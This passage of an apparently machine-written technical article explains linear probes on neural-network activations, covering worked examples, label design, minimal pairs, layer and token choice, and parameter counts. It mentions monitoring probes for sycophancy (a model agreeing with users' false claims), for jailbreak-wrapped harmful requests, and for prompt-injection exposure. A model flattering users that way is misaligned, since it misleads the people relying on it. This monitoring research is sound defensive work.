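# Linear probes on the hidden layers of neural networks, and what they cost on very large models

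## What a linear probe reads, and from what

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a neural network's internal state, without changing the network, to find out what information can be read from it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term in work on image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed throughout a model. Around the same time, language researchers were asking whether they could recover a word's grammatical category or a sentence's length from the hidden layers of their models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still count probing classifiers among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent.

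### Layers, activations and weights

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of learned numbers (the weight matrix), adds a learned constant (a bias) to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. The list of numbers that a hidden layer produces for a particular input is its activation, and the length of that list is the layer's width, d.

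A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (exclusive or, XOR). It has one hidden layer of width 2. That layer's weight matrix has two rows, both (1, 1), and its biases are 0 and −1, so it computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1, replacing any negative result with 0. The output layer subtracts twice the second hidden entry from the first.

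| Input | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The activation depends on the input, but the weight matrix holds the same four 1s in every row of the table, whether or not the network runs. So an activation contains information about an input, as this network has processed it, while a weight matrix can only contain information about the network.

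Large language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which keep one vector per token. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds to it. The running vector is called the residual stream, and researchers often attach probes to it.

### The probe and its training

Alain and Bengio define the probe on a layer with activation h as

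f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W has one row per class and one column per entry of h, and b has one number per class. W is the probe's weight matrix and is separate from the network's. Multiplying h by W and adding b gives one score per class. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all.

Suppose a layer of width 3 produces h = (2, −1, 0.5) for some word, and a probe classifies the word as singular or plural. The plural row of the probe's weight matrix W is (0.5, −1, 0) with bias 0, and the singular row is (−0.5, 0.5, 1) with bias 0.5.

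- Plural score: 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2.
- Singular score: −1 − 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5.
- Softmax: e² ≈ 7.39 and e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, so the probe gives plural about 92.4% and singular about 7.6%.

Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.08 if the word is plural and about 2.58 if it is singular. In the singular case, gradient descent moves the plural row away from h and the singular row towards it. One step of size 0.1 raises the probability of "singular" for this word from 7.6% to about 21%. The probe's weights settle after many such steps on labelled examples.

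Training changes only the probe's W and b. The network stays frozen because Alain and Bengio block the gradient from flowing back into it. Otherwise, training would start to change the layer to encode the label, and the probe would be measuring the effect of its own training. For a numerical label such as a date, Barez and colleagues give the same formula without the softmax.

### Why the probe is linear

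The most practical reason to keep the probe linear is that its training problem is convex. For one example, the loss equals the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores, minus the score of the correct class. The scores are linear in W and b, and the log of summed exponentials is a convex function, so the loss is convex in W and b, as is its sum over examples. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum. Training runs that start from different random values reach the same training loss if they run long enough, so an unlucky start can't explain a bad result. Alain and Bengio point out that a probe with a hidden layer loses this property, and they thought it premature to use one.

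Then there is limited capacity. A linear probe can only divide the space of activations with flat cuts. On the raw inputs of the XOR network no straight line separates the 1s from the 0s, and the best one gets three of the four cases right. On the hidden activations a line does it perfectly. The gain has to come from the hidden layer, because the probe is too weak to have produced it. A probe with its own hidden layer would have scored 100% in both places, having worked out XOR for itself. Barez and colleagues raise this worry about complex probes generally: when one succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the property was encoded in the layer or whether the probe computed it from other signals. (A linear probe can still memorise if the layer is wide and the examples few, which is why controls matter.)

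Finally, the network's own last layer reads the hidden layer before it linearly. In the toy network, the output is h₁ − 2h₂. An ordinary classifier also ends in a linear layer, and training pushes the last hidden layer toward representations that a linear layer can read. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, extend the argument to the middle of a transformer, where attention also moves information between tokens through linear maps. They prove that any feature the model decodes through such a linear interface must lie in the same subspace in every context.

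Their experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem, since the theorem assumes that the feature is linearly decodable. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a nonlinear output head in place of the usual linear one. The nonlinear head reached about 95% validation accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. With some random seeds, the network arranged its numbers in a circular pattern, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. This is only one small task, but it suggests that linear probes work as well as they do partly because the models themselves contain linear components that read the hidden states.

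How far this applies to middle layers is less settled. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that two much-cited proofs of linear structure in language models apply only to the last layer, just before the output, and don't justify claims about earlier layers.

### Present, or easy to read

In the table above, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activation, so the activation doesn't determine which of the two was the input. If the four inputs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits of information and the activation carries only 1.5.

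This is an instance of the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Write I(T; X) for the mutual information between a label T and an input X, that is, how many bits of uncertainty about T disappear once X is known. If a network computes layer H₁ from X and then H₂ from H₁, then

I(T; X) ≥ I(T; H₁) ≥ I(T; H₂)

Likewise, a later layer cannot contain more information about the input itself than an earlier one. For a transformer, the inequality applies to a layer's vectors at all token positions taken together. The vector at a single position may well gain information with depth, because attention brings it in from other positions.

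Labels often become easier for a linear probe to read in deeper layers. A linear probe can't compute XOR from the input, but it can do so easily one layer later. Alain and Bengio found that their probes on a large image classifier improved almost steadily with depth. They illustrate the idea with a photograph of a lion, shown as a picture and as the raw hexadecimal contents of a file. The hexadecimal version contains more information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only from the picture.

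Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put this into a formula. Fix a family V of predictors that the reader may use. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of V can reach when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can reach without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

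If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, the XOR inputs provide 0 bits about the label, because the best a linear probe trained with cross-entropy can do is predict 50–50 for every input. The hidden activations provide the full 1 bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle determines the plain text, but from which an interceptor can learn nothing in practice until someone decrypts it. They describe computation as creating usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead describes computation as making existing information more usable, which doesn't violate the inequality. The disagreement is over wording, because the inequality is a theorem about readers that can compute any function, and a linear probe cannot.

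*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues against limiting a probe's complexity. If probing is meant to measure mutual information, the right probe is the most accurate one available, because any probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the information and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, finding the structure is no different from having "just learned the task".

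The argument is sound, but it undermines the measurement it is meant to justify. Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a context-dependent vector, holds exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, provided no two of its vectors coincide, so the answer is known before anyone trains a probe. Their experiments also show how far real probes are from ideal ones. For each estimate they trained 50 multilayer probes and kept the best. In six of eleven languages, BERT's vectors still came out with slightly less information about parts of speech than fastText vectors, which ignore context, although this is impossible in theory. Even these large probes were probably measuring how easy the label was to learn from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying this "ease of extraction" instead, but admit that nobody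 had a rigorous definition of it.

The assumption that no two vectors coincide now has stronger support for the models behind today's chatbots. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts give different final-token activations in a standard decoder-only transformer, with probability one over the random initial weights. Hand-picked weights, like those of the XOR network, can be exceptions. The researchers also ran 100,000 prompts through several models, made around 5 billion comparisons per search and found no two identical activations. From the activations at all positions of one layer of GPT-2 Small, they reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error.

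When a linear probe fails on a label that the prompt determines, the activations probably still contain the information, but in a form the probe can't use. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest activations were about 0.001 apart. That is enough to tell two prompts apart in principle, but it doesn't help a probe that must sort thousands of prompts with one flat boundary.

Whether a linear probe can read information from a layer can depend on how the label is worded. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones scored 62–75%. Probes trained to distinguish "my" discs from "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, scored 99% in the fourth of the model's seven layers. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one label into the other,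 but the conversion is an XOR (a disc's colour depends on whose disc it is combined with whose move it is), which a linear probe can't compute.

### Three things called probing

The linear probes described so far work on a network's activations. The literature also uses "probe" for two procedures that start from the network's weights, and their costs are very different.

In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) try to infer what an undocumented model was trained on from its weights alone. The obvious tool is a linear classifier that takes a whole weight matrix as its input. For the XOR network, that input would be the four numbers 1, 1, 1, 1. Each training example is an entire network, labelled with a property of that network, such as the kinds of image it was trained on. The classifier learns from the weights of many models without running any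 of them, whereas a linear probe on activations learns from running a single model on many inputs.

Horwitz and colleagues use the word "probing" for a different method. They choose a vector u, feed it through a network or multiply it by one layer's weight matrix, and look at the response. With the XOR network's weight matrix, u = (1, 0) gives (1, 1) and u = (1, −1) gives (0, 0). They train u, which is called a probe vector, until the responses of different networks reveal the fact of interest. A probe vector is an input to a layer, whereas a linear probe makes a prediction from a layer's output.

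The number of parameters in a linear probe grows with the width of the layer it reads. A single probe vector is likewise only as long as one side of the weight matrix. A linear classifier on weights grows with the product of the matrix's two sides, and according to Horwitz and colleagues it often needs more than a billion parameters.

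## Choosing the labels, the layer and the token position

A probe learns whatever best separates the labelled examples, which may not be the property the researcher had in mind. So the researcher has to decide what the label means, and remove easier ways of predicting it from the data, before choosing which of the network's activations to read.

### What the label means

Even a label like "false" can be ambiguous, because a statement can be false without the model treating it as false. A probe for one may miss the other. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) addresses this problem for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false claims. A model that never learned a fact agrees with a false version of it out of ignorance rather than deference. Wu and Wei therefore kept only the 71,708 facts for which a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, accepted the true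 version and rejected the false one. They expected larger models to know these facts too.

The cleanest labels come from looking facts up in a database. For a dataset of true and false statements, Wu and Wei took facts from Wikidata5M, a large database about people, places and works, and swapped the answers to make the false versions, so nobody had to judge each sentence. No such database exists for harmfulness, so researchers use human votes or other language models. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, required two language-model judges to agree with the intended label for two of the study's three concepts, then verified 30–40% of those examples by hand.

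For the third concept, whether a situation is high-stakes, Checkervarty reused ratings by GPT-4o. Ratings of 8 and above count as positive, ratings of 3 and below count as negative, and examples rated in between are excluded. This removes doubtful labels, but a probe in use will also encounter doubtful cases, so its score on such a test set is somewhat better than its performance in use would be.

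### Cheaper cues and matched pairs

The usual score for probes of this kind is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Wu and Wei ran a bag-of-words classifier on public safety datasets. This kind of classifier uses the words and word pairs in a text, with almost no information about how they fit together. It reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on the 14 datasets where they could score it. On seven of the 14, a probe needed only 32 labels to reach 0.90. A high probe score on these datasets may reflect the model's representation of harm or the vocabulary of the texts, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

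Their remedy is the minimal pair: two examples with opposite labels that share all their text except the part that decides the label.

| Property | Positive example | Negative example | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps | Bruce Darnell served in United States Army | Lookup in a database |
| Harmful request | tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home | the same, with "stage money" for "twenty pound" | Written as a pair by the language model Claude |
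| Policy violation | A request and reply, shown with a rule the reply breaks | The same request and reply, shown with a rule it doesn't break | Human votes or category lists in the source dataset |

When a positive and a negative example share text, a classifier that sees only that text must give both the same score, so its AUROC over such pairs is exactly 0.5. Checkervarty uses this for whole conversations. Both versions of a conversation start with the same user message, but the reply carries out the instruction in only one of them, so knowing the topic doesn't help a classifier tell them apart.

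The changed words can still give away the label. In the dataset of facts, every false answer is the true answer for some other subject, so "Marine Corps" is not in itself a sign of falsehood. The harmful requests were harder to balance. Once all the pairs were written, "never" appeared only on the harmful side in 13,896 more pairs than only on the harmless side, and "own" had the opposite imbalance, of 14,815 pairs. Wu and Wei edited many of these pairs, reducing the imbalances to 7,377 and 5,988 out of more than 500,000 pairs.

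Spelling was also a problem. Wu and Wei dropped facts in which the subject and the answer share a word, because a person's given name usually appears in their full name. But the apostrophe let "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi" through. A classifier that saw one statement at a time, with no other knowledge, reached 0.85 on the statements about given names.

It's therefore worth training a simple classifier on the same examples and reporting its score next to the probe's. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires the probe to beat a word-based classifier by at least 10 percentage points on one of its datasets. It's also worth testing a classifier that uses only text length, since the two halves of a pair can differ in length.

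Some cues take more than word counts to pick up. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model that separated prompts leading to a certain unusual kind of response from other prompts. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) peaked at 0.866. An identical probe on a 1-billion-parameter model, which never produced such responses, still reached 0.72, because the prompts in question were more ambiguous and any competent model represents ambiguity. Roughly 14 points remain for the larger model, and part of that may only mean that it reads the same prompt in more detail. (A control task, which asks how much a probe can learn from arbitrary labels, tests for a different problem, memorisation.)

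### Splitting the data

Splitting the examples at random puts near-copies in both the training set and the test set. Each fact in the sycophancy dataset, for example, appears in 20 examples, with ten phrasings in two versions each, so a probe could score well on the test set by recognising facts from training. The minimum precaution is to keep all examples built from one item in the same set. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which trains probes on models' written reasoning, puts all examples based on one question in the same cross-validation fold.

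That still leaves the same topics in the training and test sets. Wu and Wei avoid this by splitting their facts by relation, so that all statements of one type go into the same set. The probe is tested on statements about spouses, original languages and given names after training on other kinds of fact, so a probe that had only learned which birthplaces sound right would fail.

The held-out data determine what a probe's test score can show. Wu and Wei wrapped their harmful and harmless requests in 261 jailbreaks, which are texts or encodings meant to make a model comply. They split this dataset by request and not by jailbreak, so a high test score shows that the probe works on new requests but doesn't show whether it works on new jailbreaks.

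Checkervarty's design is stricter. Language models wrote the training conversations, while the 14 test sets came from existing datasets, including medical transcripts, chatbot logs and records of models using software tools. A search found no exact or near duplicates between the training and test data.

### How many examples a probe needs

Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT, a 27-billion-parameter chat model from Google, using 10 to 590 generated conversations. Each probe was trained to detect one concept, which was either high-stakes situations, replies harmful to a person, or replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models each wrote a training set for every concept, using a prompt that described the kinds of conversation in the test sets.

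Cutting the training set from 590 to 80 examples lowered the AUROC of the high-stakes probes by 0.007 to 0.024, depending on which model wrote the data, and that of the harmful-reply probes by 0.013 to 0.055. The instruction probes lost 0.076 to 0.208.

To test whether instruction following is harder to learn, Checkervarty tagged every training conversation with the test set it resembled and drew three learning curves for each test set: one from matching conversations only, one from the whole mixture, and one from the mixture without the matching conversations. The measure is the half-gain size, the number of examples at which a fitted curve reaches half of its total improvement.

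| Concept | Half-gain size, matching examples only | Mixed examples needed to equal one matching example (R) | AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and scored on the others (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 | about 1 | 0.98 |
| Harmful | 7 | about 2 | 0.86 |
| Instruction | 11 | about 5 | 0.80 |

With matching examples, the three concepts are almost equally easy to learn. They differ mainly in how much examples of one kind help with another. A probe trained on high-stakes medical conversations also does well on high-stakes chatbot conversations. But training a probe on refusals of harmless requests helps little with detecting models that contradict a document, although both count as not following the instruction. Training examples must therefore cover each kind of failure separately. Checkervarty calculates that this lack of coverage explains 79% of the gap in half-gain size (on a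 logarithmic scale) between instruction and the other two concepts, and 66% when real conversations replace generated ones.

The instruction concept had six test sets and the others four, which might look like the whole explanation. But the number of kinds matters only if they fail to substitute for each other. For K kinds of conversation, Checkervarty proposes the estimate

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

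R is 1 when a probe transfers perfectly (T = 1) and equals K when it transfers no better than chance (T = 0.5). For real instruction conversations, K is 6 and T is 0.59, so the formula gives an R of 5.1, and the measured value was 4.7. For generated conversations, T is 0.80 and the formula gives 3, but the measured value was 5. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 test sets on real data and 8 of 13 on generated data. The estimate is rough, but a researcher can compute it before seeing any real traffic.

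The account is convincing for these three concepts, but that is a small sample. The fitted curves are also imprecise. For about a third of them, the interval around the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten. Besides the 80 examples, Checkervarty used separate labelled conversations from the same sources as the test sets to decide when to stop training: 1,908 for high-stakes, 290 for harmful and 404 for instruction. Someone with only 80 labels in total shouldn't expect the same results.

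More training data can make a probe worse if it is the wrong kind. When Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote instruction examples from a general prompt that didn't describe the test conversations, the average AUROC fell from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590.

The size of the probed model matters too. Wu and Wei trained linear probes for true and false statements on seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with up to a million labels. They define the error E as 1 minus AUROC and fit it with

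E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · Bᵍ / (Bᵍ + (D√N)ᵍ)

Here N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels and E(N) is the floor that the error approaches with unlimited labels. With no labels, the fraction is 1 and the error is at the chance level of 0.5. The fraction falls to one half when D√N equals B. For a linear probe on the last token, the fit gives B = 304 and g = 0.61. Getting the error halfway from chance to its floor therefore takes about 304/√7 ≈ 115 labels for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 36 for a 72-billion-parameter model. Getting 90% of the way takes 9^(1/0.61) ≈ 37 times as many labels, or about 4,200 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

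Checkervarty attributes less than 10% of the variation in half-gain size to the probed model, the generator and the prompt together, which is hard to reconcile with Wu and Wei's result on model size. Wu and Wei have better evidence on the effect of size because they compared seven sizes of the same model family over a much wider range. However, their constant B differs between tasks and model families, so the formula alone is not enough to calculate how many labels a new concept needs.

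### Sweeping the layers

Researchers find out which layers a property can be read from by training a separate probe on each layer and comparing the scores. Alain and Bengio did this on ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They averaged each channel of the feature maps to keep the probes small. On held-out images, the error was 0.94 for the probe after the first block and 0.31 for the probe after the sixteenth and last block.

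The error rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77, in the middle of ResNet-50, where the number of channels doubled from 512 to 1,024. It then fell to 0.51 across the six blocks with 1,024 channels. The larger number of channels in deeper blocks, which gave the later probes more inputs, therefore doesn't explain the overall fall in error.

A good probe score on a trained layer doesn't prove that training put the information there in readable form. In a second experiment, Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) before it had any training. Its weights were random, yet the probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in the later layers. Most of the improvement came from the first step that replaces negative values with zero. A linear classifier can separate the digits better using random nonlinear combinations of pixels than using the pixels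 themselves. An untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful baseline.

The sweep can also find faults. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad network for the same digits, with 128 layers and a skip connection that carried the input past the first 64. The connection made the network trainable, and its loss didn't reveal the problem. The probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first 64 layers, even though those layers' weights weren't zero.

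These results date from 2016 to 2018 and come from image classifiers. The labels were the classes the networks were trained to predict, which favours the last layer. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so there's no particular reason for its last layer to be the best one for probing whether a statement is true.

### Where language models read best

Probes for truth usually work best on a layer before the last. Wu and Wei trained probes on every layer of the seven Qwen2.5 models and found the lowest error between 64% and 80% of the way through, at every size. Probes on the first layer performed close to chance. Error rose again after the best layer, but the gap between the best and last layers shrank from 0.084 AUROC in the smallest model to 0.018 in the largest. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which a classifier on layer 12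 of 32 in Llama-3-8B distinguished true statements from lies with 94% accuracy.

Other properties often have no single best layer. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, accuracy climbed from 0.63 at layer 0 to 0.74 at layer 20 and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 through layer 76. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens a model still had to write. The error fell mostly in the middle third of the network and levelled off in the upper third. An earlier study found layers 8 to 15 the most informative for a similar task, and *How Much is Left?* concludes that the best layer depends on the setup.

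Two results go against any rule of thumb about which layer to probe. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) looked for signs that a model had read text containing hidden instructions from an attacker, and found the strongest signal in very early layers of Qwen3.5-9B. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), probes that identified the type of task in a prompt kept improving up to the final layers of GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium. The second result is weaker evidence about current systems, because the models are small and old and the tasks were synthetic.

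A layer about two thirds of the way through a large language model is a reasonable first guess, but only a sweep across layers can confirm it. The sweep needn't cover every layer. For their main results, Wu and Wei tried only five depths on most models (40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%).

Where a probe attaches within a layer can matter too. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared several points inside each layer of Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models on a multilingual text benchmark. For all but one model, choosing the best layer helped at least as much as choosing the best point within a layer. Choosing both always helped more.

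A sweep can also help decide which layers to remove from a model. In *LPASS*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025) probed each layer of several language models for simple features of program code, such as the number of lines. They then removed the layers above the best one before training the models to spot security flaws. This removed a third of BERT's layers and 72.2% of Gemma's, with no loss of precision. Their "linear probes" are small multilayer networks, so the cut-off marks the layer where such a network predicts the features best, and a linear probe might have given a different cut-off.

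### Which token to read

A probe for a whole text needs one score, but each layer has a vector for every token. When the label belongs to a single word, such as its part of speech, the natural choice is that word's own vector (the last piece, if the model splits the word into several). For a property of the whole text there are three common options:

- **Last token.** The probe reads only the vector at the final position.
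- **Mean.** The probe reads the average of the vectors at all positions.
- **Every token.** The probe scores each position separately, and the highest score counts for the text.

In most chat models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last token has access to the whole text. The first token is useless for representing the whole text, and it is often a fixed start marker whose vector is the same for every text. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of ways to combine token vectors, still includes the first token among its options.

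Because of this one-way flow, the two texts in a matched pair produce identical activations until the first word that differs, so a probe applied to an earlier position cannot do better than chance. If a researcher trains on every token and gives each the label of its text, the shared opening contributes identical vectors with opposite labels.

"Last token" needs a precise definition too. Wu and Wei put each statement into a chat template and read the final token of the template, which for Qwen2.5 is a line break after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Others read the full stop at the end of the bare statement, which can give different results.

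Reading the last token can fail on long texts, because information from an early token may be lost over the many steps of attention needed to get there. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) formalizes this. Let A(j, i) measure how strongly token i can influence position j through all the layers. In a text of n tokens, the sensitivity of the last-token reading to token i is at most K · A(n, i) for some constant K, while that of the mean over all tokens is at most (K/n) times the sum of A(j, i) over all positions j. Suppose n is 100, an early token's influences on all positions add up to 3, and its influence on the last position is only 0.001. The bounds are then 0.001K for the last token and 0.03K for the mean. These are upper limits, so they can show that the last token is insensitive to an early token, but not that the mean is more sensitive.

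The mean has the opposite weakness, since it dilutes a signal that appears in only a few tokens. If four tokens in a 400-token email each score 5 points above normal, the average score rises by only 0.05. For a linear probe it makes no difference whether the average comes before or after scoring:

(1/n) Σ wᵀhₜ = wᵀ((1/n) Σ hₜ)

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines the mean-pooled probe as scoring each token and then averaging the scores, so one can see which tokens drove the result.

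Using the highest token score as the score for the whole text preserves a strong signal that lasts only a few tokens, but a single harmless token can then cause a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens triggers the probe with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

It also matters whether a probe is used at the same token positions it was trained on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took probe directions fitted at the last token, applied them to every token and kept the highest score. This did worse in every case than reading only the last token. The paper notes that it never fitted a direction on all tokens, so the result shows only that a last-token probe doesn't transfer to this use.

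Direct comparisons haven't found one best way to choose or combine tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) probed sentences for environmental, social and governance content. The last token worked best for environmental content. For social and governance content, it was best to take the maximum of each vector entry over all tokens, which differs slightly from taking the highest score.

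The best token position also depends on the number of labels. Wu and Wei compared the last token with a learned weighting of the last 64 positions on three sizes of Qwen2.5. With 100 labels, the last token was better by 0.028 to 0.065 AUROC, and with 10,000 labels, the learned weighting was better by 0.025 to 0.046. For a first probe with a few hundred labels, the last token is the sensible default, unless the signal is likely to be short and far from the end.

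### Choosing on validation data

Picking the layer, token position or strength of any penalty on the probe's weights that gives the best score can select a result that is high by chance. Suppose a model has 40 layers, and a probe on any of them has a true AUROC of 0.80. With a test set of 100 positive and 100 negative examples, each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors were independent, the best of the 40 would score about 0.87 on average. Real errors are strongly correlated, because neighbouring layers are similar and the probes are tested on the same examples, so the bias is smaller but still upward.

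The remedy is a third set of examples, the validation set. The researcher trains all the candidate probes on the training set, uses the validation set to pick the layer and position, and scores the chosen probe once on the test set. The validation set needs to be chosen as carefully as the test set, because if it contains only familiar topics, the selection will favour a layer where probes do well on those topics.

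Published results don't always follow this rule. The main results of *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* use the layer with the highest AUROC on the held-out data itself. The paper acknowledges that this measures the strongest signal in the model, not how well a procedure for selecting the layer would do. For deployment, it recommends choosing the layer on a small separate set and then keeping it fixed.

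## Counting the parameters of a probe on activations

The choice of layer and token position fixes the length of the vector that a probe reads, and the labels fix the number of classes. For a vector of length d and C classes, W has d × C entries and b adds C more, so the total number of parameters is

d × C + C

A probe with two classes needs only one row of weights, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores. For the singular/plural probe worked through earlier, subtracting the singular row from the plural row gives (1, −1.5, −1), with bias −0.5. For h = (2, −1, 0.5), the score is 2.5, and 1/(1 + e^(−2.5)) is 92.4%, the same probability as before. A binary probe therefore has d + 1 parameters.

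### Language models

A binary probe has 4,097 parameters on Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, and 16,385 on Llama-3.1-405B, which has a width of 16,384. The larger model has about 50 times as many parameters, but its probe is only four times as large. The number of entries in a transformer's weight matrices grows with the square of its width d (which is why classifiers on the weights themselves need so much compute and memory), and larger models also have more layers. A probe on one token takes as input a single vector from a single layer. At four bytes per parameter, the larger probe takes up 66 kilobytes, and almost all the compute and storage needed to probe such a model goes to running it and storing its activations.

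A probe on a language model gets large only if it has many classes or takes the vectors of many tokens as separate inputs. A probe that uses a vector of width 4,096 to predict which of 100,000 tokens comes next has about 410 million parameters. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* concatenated the vectors from three token positions, turning a width of 3,584 into 10,752 features. Doing the same with 1,000 tokens at width 4,096 would give 4.1 million features.

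Averaging the tokens' activations keeps the count at d + 1, and learning how to weight the tokens only about doubles it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes with two vectors of length d. One is used to score each token and set its weight, and the other is applied to the weighted average. Such a probe has 8,192 parameters at width 4,096, however long the text is.

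### Feature maps

In image networks, a probe's parameter count can become unmanageably large. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Its activations form a feature map of size height × width × channels, with one number for each channel at each position.

Alain and Bengio list the feature map after the first block of ResNet-50 as 28 × 28 × 256, which makes 200,704 features. A probe for the network's 1,000 classes then needs

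200,704 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 200,705,000

parameters. The whole of ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million, so the probe is nearly eight times as large as the network. (In the standard design the map at this point is 56 × 56, which would make the probe four times larger still.) The last convolution in that block has only 64 × 256 = 16,384 weights, because it reuses them at every position. The probe has a separate coefficient for every position, channel and class.

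Inception v3, another image classifier, has one point with 426,320 features, where a full probe would have 426 million parameters and take up 1.7 gigabytes. Alain and Bengio write that its first few layers have a few million features and that a single probe there takes up a few gigabytes or more, which exceeds the size of all the model's parameters. A probe on a million features with 1,000 classes would have a billion parameters and take up 4 gigabytes, which is consistent with their figure.

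Alain and Bengio suggest three ways to shrink a probe on a large layer. The simplest is to pick some features at random and use the same ones for every image. With 1,000 features and 1,000 classes, each probe has 1,001,000 parameters. Random selection worked best for them on Inception v3, but it favours smaller layers. A layer with 4,000 features keeps a quarter of them, while the one with 426,320 keeps about 0.2%. A smaller layer may therefore score better only because it keeps a larger share of its features. Alain and Bengio found no simple way to make the comparison fair, though 13 of their 17 probes were on layers with more than 100,000 features and so kept less than 1% each.

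Another option is to learn a projection, a matrix that turns the d features into k new ones, and to put the probe on top. The projection has k × d entries, so the total is k × d + k × C + C parameters. For the first block of ResNet-50, this is smaller than the full probe only if k is below about 995. With k = 100 the total is 20 million, a tenth of the full probe's size but still most of the network's. For a binary probe, a learned projection never reduces the total, since even k = 1 adds d entries. Alain and Bengio call this "probably a worse idea than it sounds" because of the projection's own parameters. Training the projection and the probe together also makes the problem non-convex, so different runs may end with different probes.

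Pooling (averaging each channel over all its positions, the method used for ResNet-50) leaves 256 features after the first block and a probe of 257,000 parameters, but it discards information about location. On a 2 × 2 map, a channel with a 4 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere has an average of 1, and so does a channel with a 4 in the bottom right corner and 0 elsewhere, or a 1 in every position. A pooled probe is equivalent to a full probe that must use the same coefficient for a channel at every position, so it can learn that a picture contains fur but not where the fur is. Averaging each quarter of the map separately would keep some of this information but produce four times as many features.

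| Blocks of ResNet-50 | Feature map, as Alain and Bengio list it | Parameters of a full probe | Parameters after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 28 × 28 × 256 | 200.7 million | 257,000 |
| 4–7 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401.4 million | 513,000 |
| 8–13 | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200.7 million | 1,025,000 |
| 14–16 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100.4 million | 2,049,000 |

Pooled probes also differ in size across layers. Those on the last blocks have eight times as many parameters as those on the first, even though the last blocks have smaller full feature maps.

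### Fitting labels that mean nothing

Overfitting is a bigger problem than storage. A probe with too many features can fit its training examples whatever their labels are, in which case its training score is not evidence about the network.

To see why, write the labels as +1 and −1 and ask for a probe that gives every training example exactly its label:

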